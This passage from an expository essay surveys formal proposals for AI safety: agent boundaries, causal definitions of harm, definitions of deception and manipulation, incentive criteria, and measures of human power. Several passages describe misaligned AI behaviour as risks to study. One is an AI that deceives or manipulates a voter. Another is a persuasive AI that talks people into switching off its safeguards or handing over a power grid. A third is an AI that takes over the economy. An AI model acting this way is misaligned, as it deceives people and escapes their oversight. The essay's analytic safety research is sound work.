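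Taking boundaries from the law would give the AI an answer where causal structure gives none, and people could change that answer through politics. It would also copy the law's mistakes. Laws that allowed slavery treated some people as part of other people's property, and an AI that took its boundaries from those laws would have returned anyone who escaped.

**A person the AI can predict.** Lakin suggested that people are sovereign from an observer's viewpoint only while the observer lacks information about their internal state. He thought the idea of a boundary would no longer hold if someone could scan and simulate a person's brain. Critch's measures support only part of this. Suppose an AI scans a woman's brain once and can then simulate her perfectly from what she sees and does. The scan adds a great deal of exfiltration. Afterwards, the environment contains an exact copy of her interior,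 so her real interior provides no further information about what happens next. Exfiltration therefore falls to zero, which would indicate perfect privacy even though she has none left.

Her infiltration doesn't change, because the copy adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the original. She is still separate from her surroundings, but much easier to exploit. The AI could try a million messages on the copy and send her the one that worked best. Davidad tentatively proposed using boundaries to identify the humans, then defining a cooperative game in which the designers choose to count them as players even if the AI could predict everything they do.

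### A rule for part of safety

Proponents have never claimed the rule is enough. Lakin wrote that the absence of piercing captures a good part of safety but not all of it. Davidad's separate requirements for air, water and food would cover the case of an AI that destroyed someone's food. They might also cover the case of an AI that took over the economy, waited until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stopped maintaining the machines that kept them alive. A participant in the exchange about davidad's hypothesis described the second case as an evil act that would violate no human boundary.

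*boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* supports a limited rule because it might be easier to remove the risk of catastrophe first and work out the rest of alignment later. By August 2023 davidad also planned to keep superintelligent systems in a box and accept only verified plans from them. This plan partly answers the argument about Steve, which assumes the AI acts on its own.

A limited rule also does less damage if the AI only obeys it and doesn't enforce it on others. An AI that never crosses boundaries won't operate on a tumour, but it won't stop a human surgeon from operating. People would lose some of the benefits of AI medicine but be no worse off than they are now. Surgery becomes a serious problem only if the AI also enforces the rule on others, as in davidad's night-watchman proposal.

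That defence works for cancer but not for the manipulative message. A sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people into switching off its safeguards or handing over control of a power grid, so persuasion can lead to catastrophe. Clean air and water don't protect against this, which is why davidad asked for additional criteria.

### Harm in causal models

Other researchers have defined the missing concepts in causal models. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they have since expanded, start with an action that causes one outcome when a different action would have led to another. If u(o) is how good the actual outcome is for the person, u(o′) how good the alternative is, and d a default level, the harm is

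max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

A successful operation causes no harm if every alternative would have left the patient worse off. Whether withholding a cure counts as harm depends on the default utility. If death has a utility of 0 and recovery has a utility of 1, withholding the cure does one unit of harm when the default is 1 and none when it is 0.

Beckers and colleagues disagree with Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) partly over the default, because that paper measures harm against a default action instead. In one of its examples, a theft leaves Bob with $1 when he would otherwise have had more. If he would have had $100, the formula of Beckers and colleagues gives no harm when the default is $1, and gives the full loss of $99 only when the default is at least $100.

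They also disagree about how many people two medical treatments harm. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Richens and his co-authors count no harm from the first treatment and harm to 10% from the second, because half of those it kills would have survived untreated. Beckers and colleagues count harm to 20% from the second and 16% from the first, because four-fifths of those who die after the first treatment would have recovered with the second. The two teams disagree even though a causal model of the disease contains all the facts in this example.

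Neither definition requires a Markov blanket, but both require a judgement about what is good for people. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model and assumes that experiments track a variable for whether the outcome is good. The boundary proposal was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

Harm also differs from disrespect for autonomy. If a surgeon secretly removes a tumour from a patient who has refused surgery, this may not count as harm under the formula above, since the patient lives longer. Davidad treated harm, disrespect for autonomy and exclusion from cooperation as separate wrongs, so a definition of harm would leave the other two undefined.

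### Manipulation in causal models

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that researchers have used causal games, which are causal graphs with players and goals, to define honest, deceptive and manipulative AI. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines one agent as deceiving another about a claim if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the claim, and the first does not believe it. In the paper's example, an agent that may be strong or weak wants to avoid an attack. When it is weak, it behaves so that its opponent believes it is strong and doesn't attack.

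This would catch the message to the voter if it contained a lie she believed, but not if it frightened her with true stories about rare crimes. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies a subtler method, in which a sender tries to convince someone that one thing causes another by choosing which variables to disclose. For example, a company could publish accurate figures on its vitamins and its customers' health but leave out their income. A reader who assumed nothing important was missing might conclude that the vitamins made people healthier.

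*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a similar account based on reflective choice but says that no single definition covers every variety. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition.

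Another approach looks at what the AI stands to gain. *MONA* (2025) uses a criterion from earlier work on causal diagrams. An AI that makes a single decision can gain by controlling a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. For example, if an AI earns money when people vote yes, the chain runs from its message through the voter's beliefs to its reward. The paper's training method removes such incentives for states beyond the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates them for all later states. A developer can use the criterion to find an incentive before any harm occurs. But a tutor paid for good exam results has the same incentive to change what pupils believe, so the criterion doesn't separate teaching from manipulation.

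### Autonomy as the power to reach goals

A further line of work measures what people are able to do. Empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions could carry into the future state of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with a measure based on goals, called individual power:

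individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over a list of possible goals, and C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she pursued it. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more relative weight to goals she can achieve reliably.

A lift with four buttons shows the difference between individual power and empowerment. If each button takes the passenger to the floor on its label, her individual power is log₂ 4 = 2, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone rewires the lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor, and she keeps pressing the button for the floor she wants, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell from her destination where she wanted to go. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her individual power falls to minus infinity because she never reaches her floor. An AI that maximised empowerment might replace the buttons with a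 panel that changes the lift's lighting to any of 1,024 colours, which would give her 10 bits of influence but no way to leave the ground floor.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power sets a minimum for the two information measures, but high scores on those measures don't guarantee that an agent can reach its goals. The same is true of infiltration, which also counts bits regardless of what they do for the person. In their simulations of random environments, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers don't claim that any of the measures is a safe goal for an AI.

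Protecting a person's power handles several cases that guarding her boundary misses. Destroying her food, encasing her house in concrete or withholding a cure would reduce what she could achieve, and removing a tumour would increase it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a power-based objective that considers any condition a human might want to bring about, so the AI need not work out what people value. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations, with a fair way of combining different people's power. Both approaches still require identifying the people and which actions are theirs, so a correctly found boundary could supply one of their inputs.

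A lie can reduce a person's power by making her choose the wrong means, such as a bus that doesn't go to the polling station. But individual power is calculated over every goal on the list, whichever one she has. If the message to the voter changes what she wants and leaves her just as able to get it, her power stays the same. An AI could detect the change by comparing her new goal with the one she would have reached by her own reflection. To do that, it would need to know which processes in her interior count as reflection, and a causal graph of her brain would not label them.
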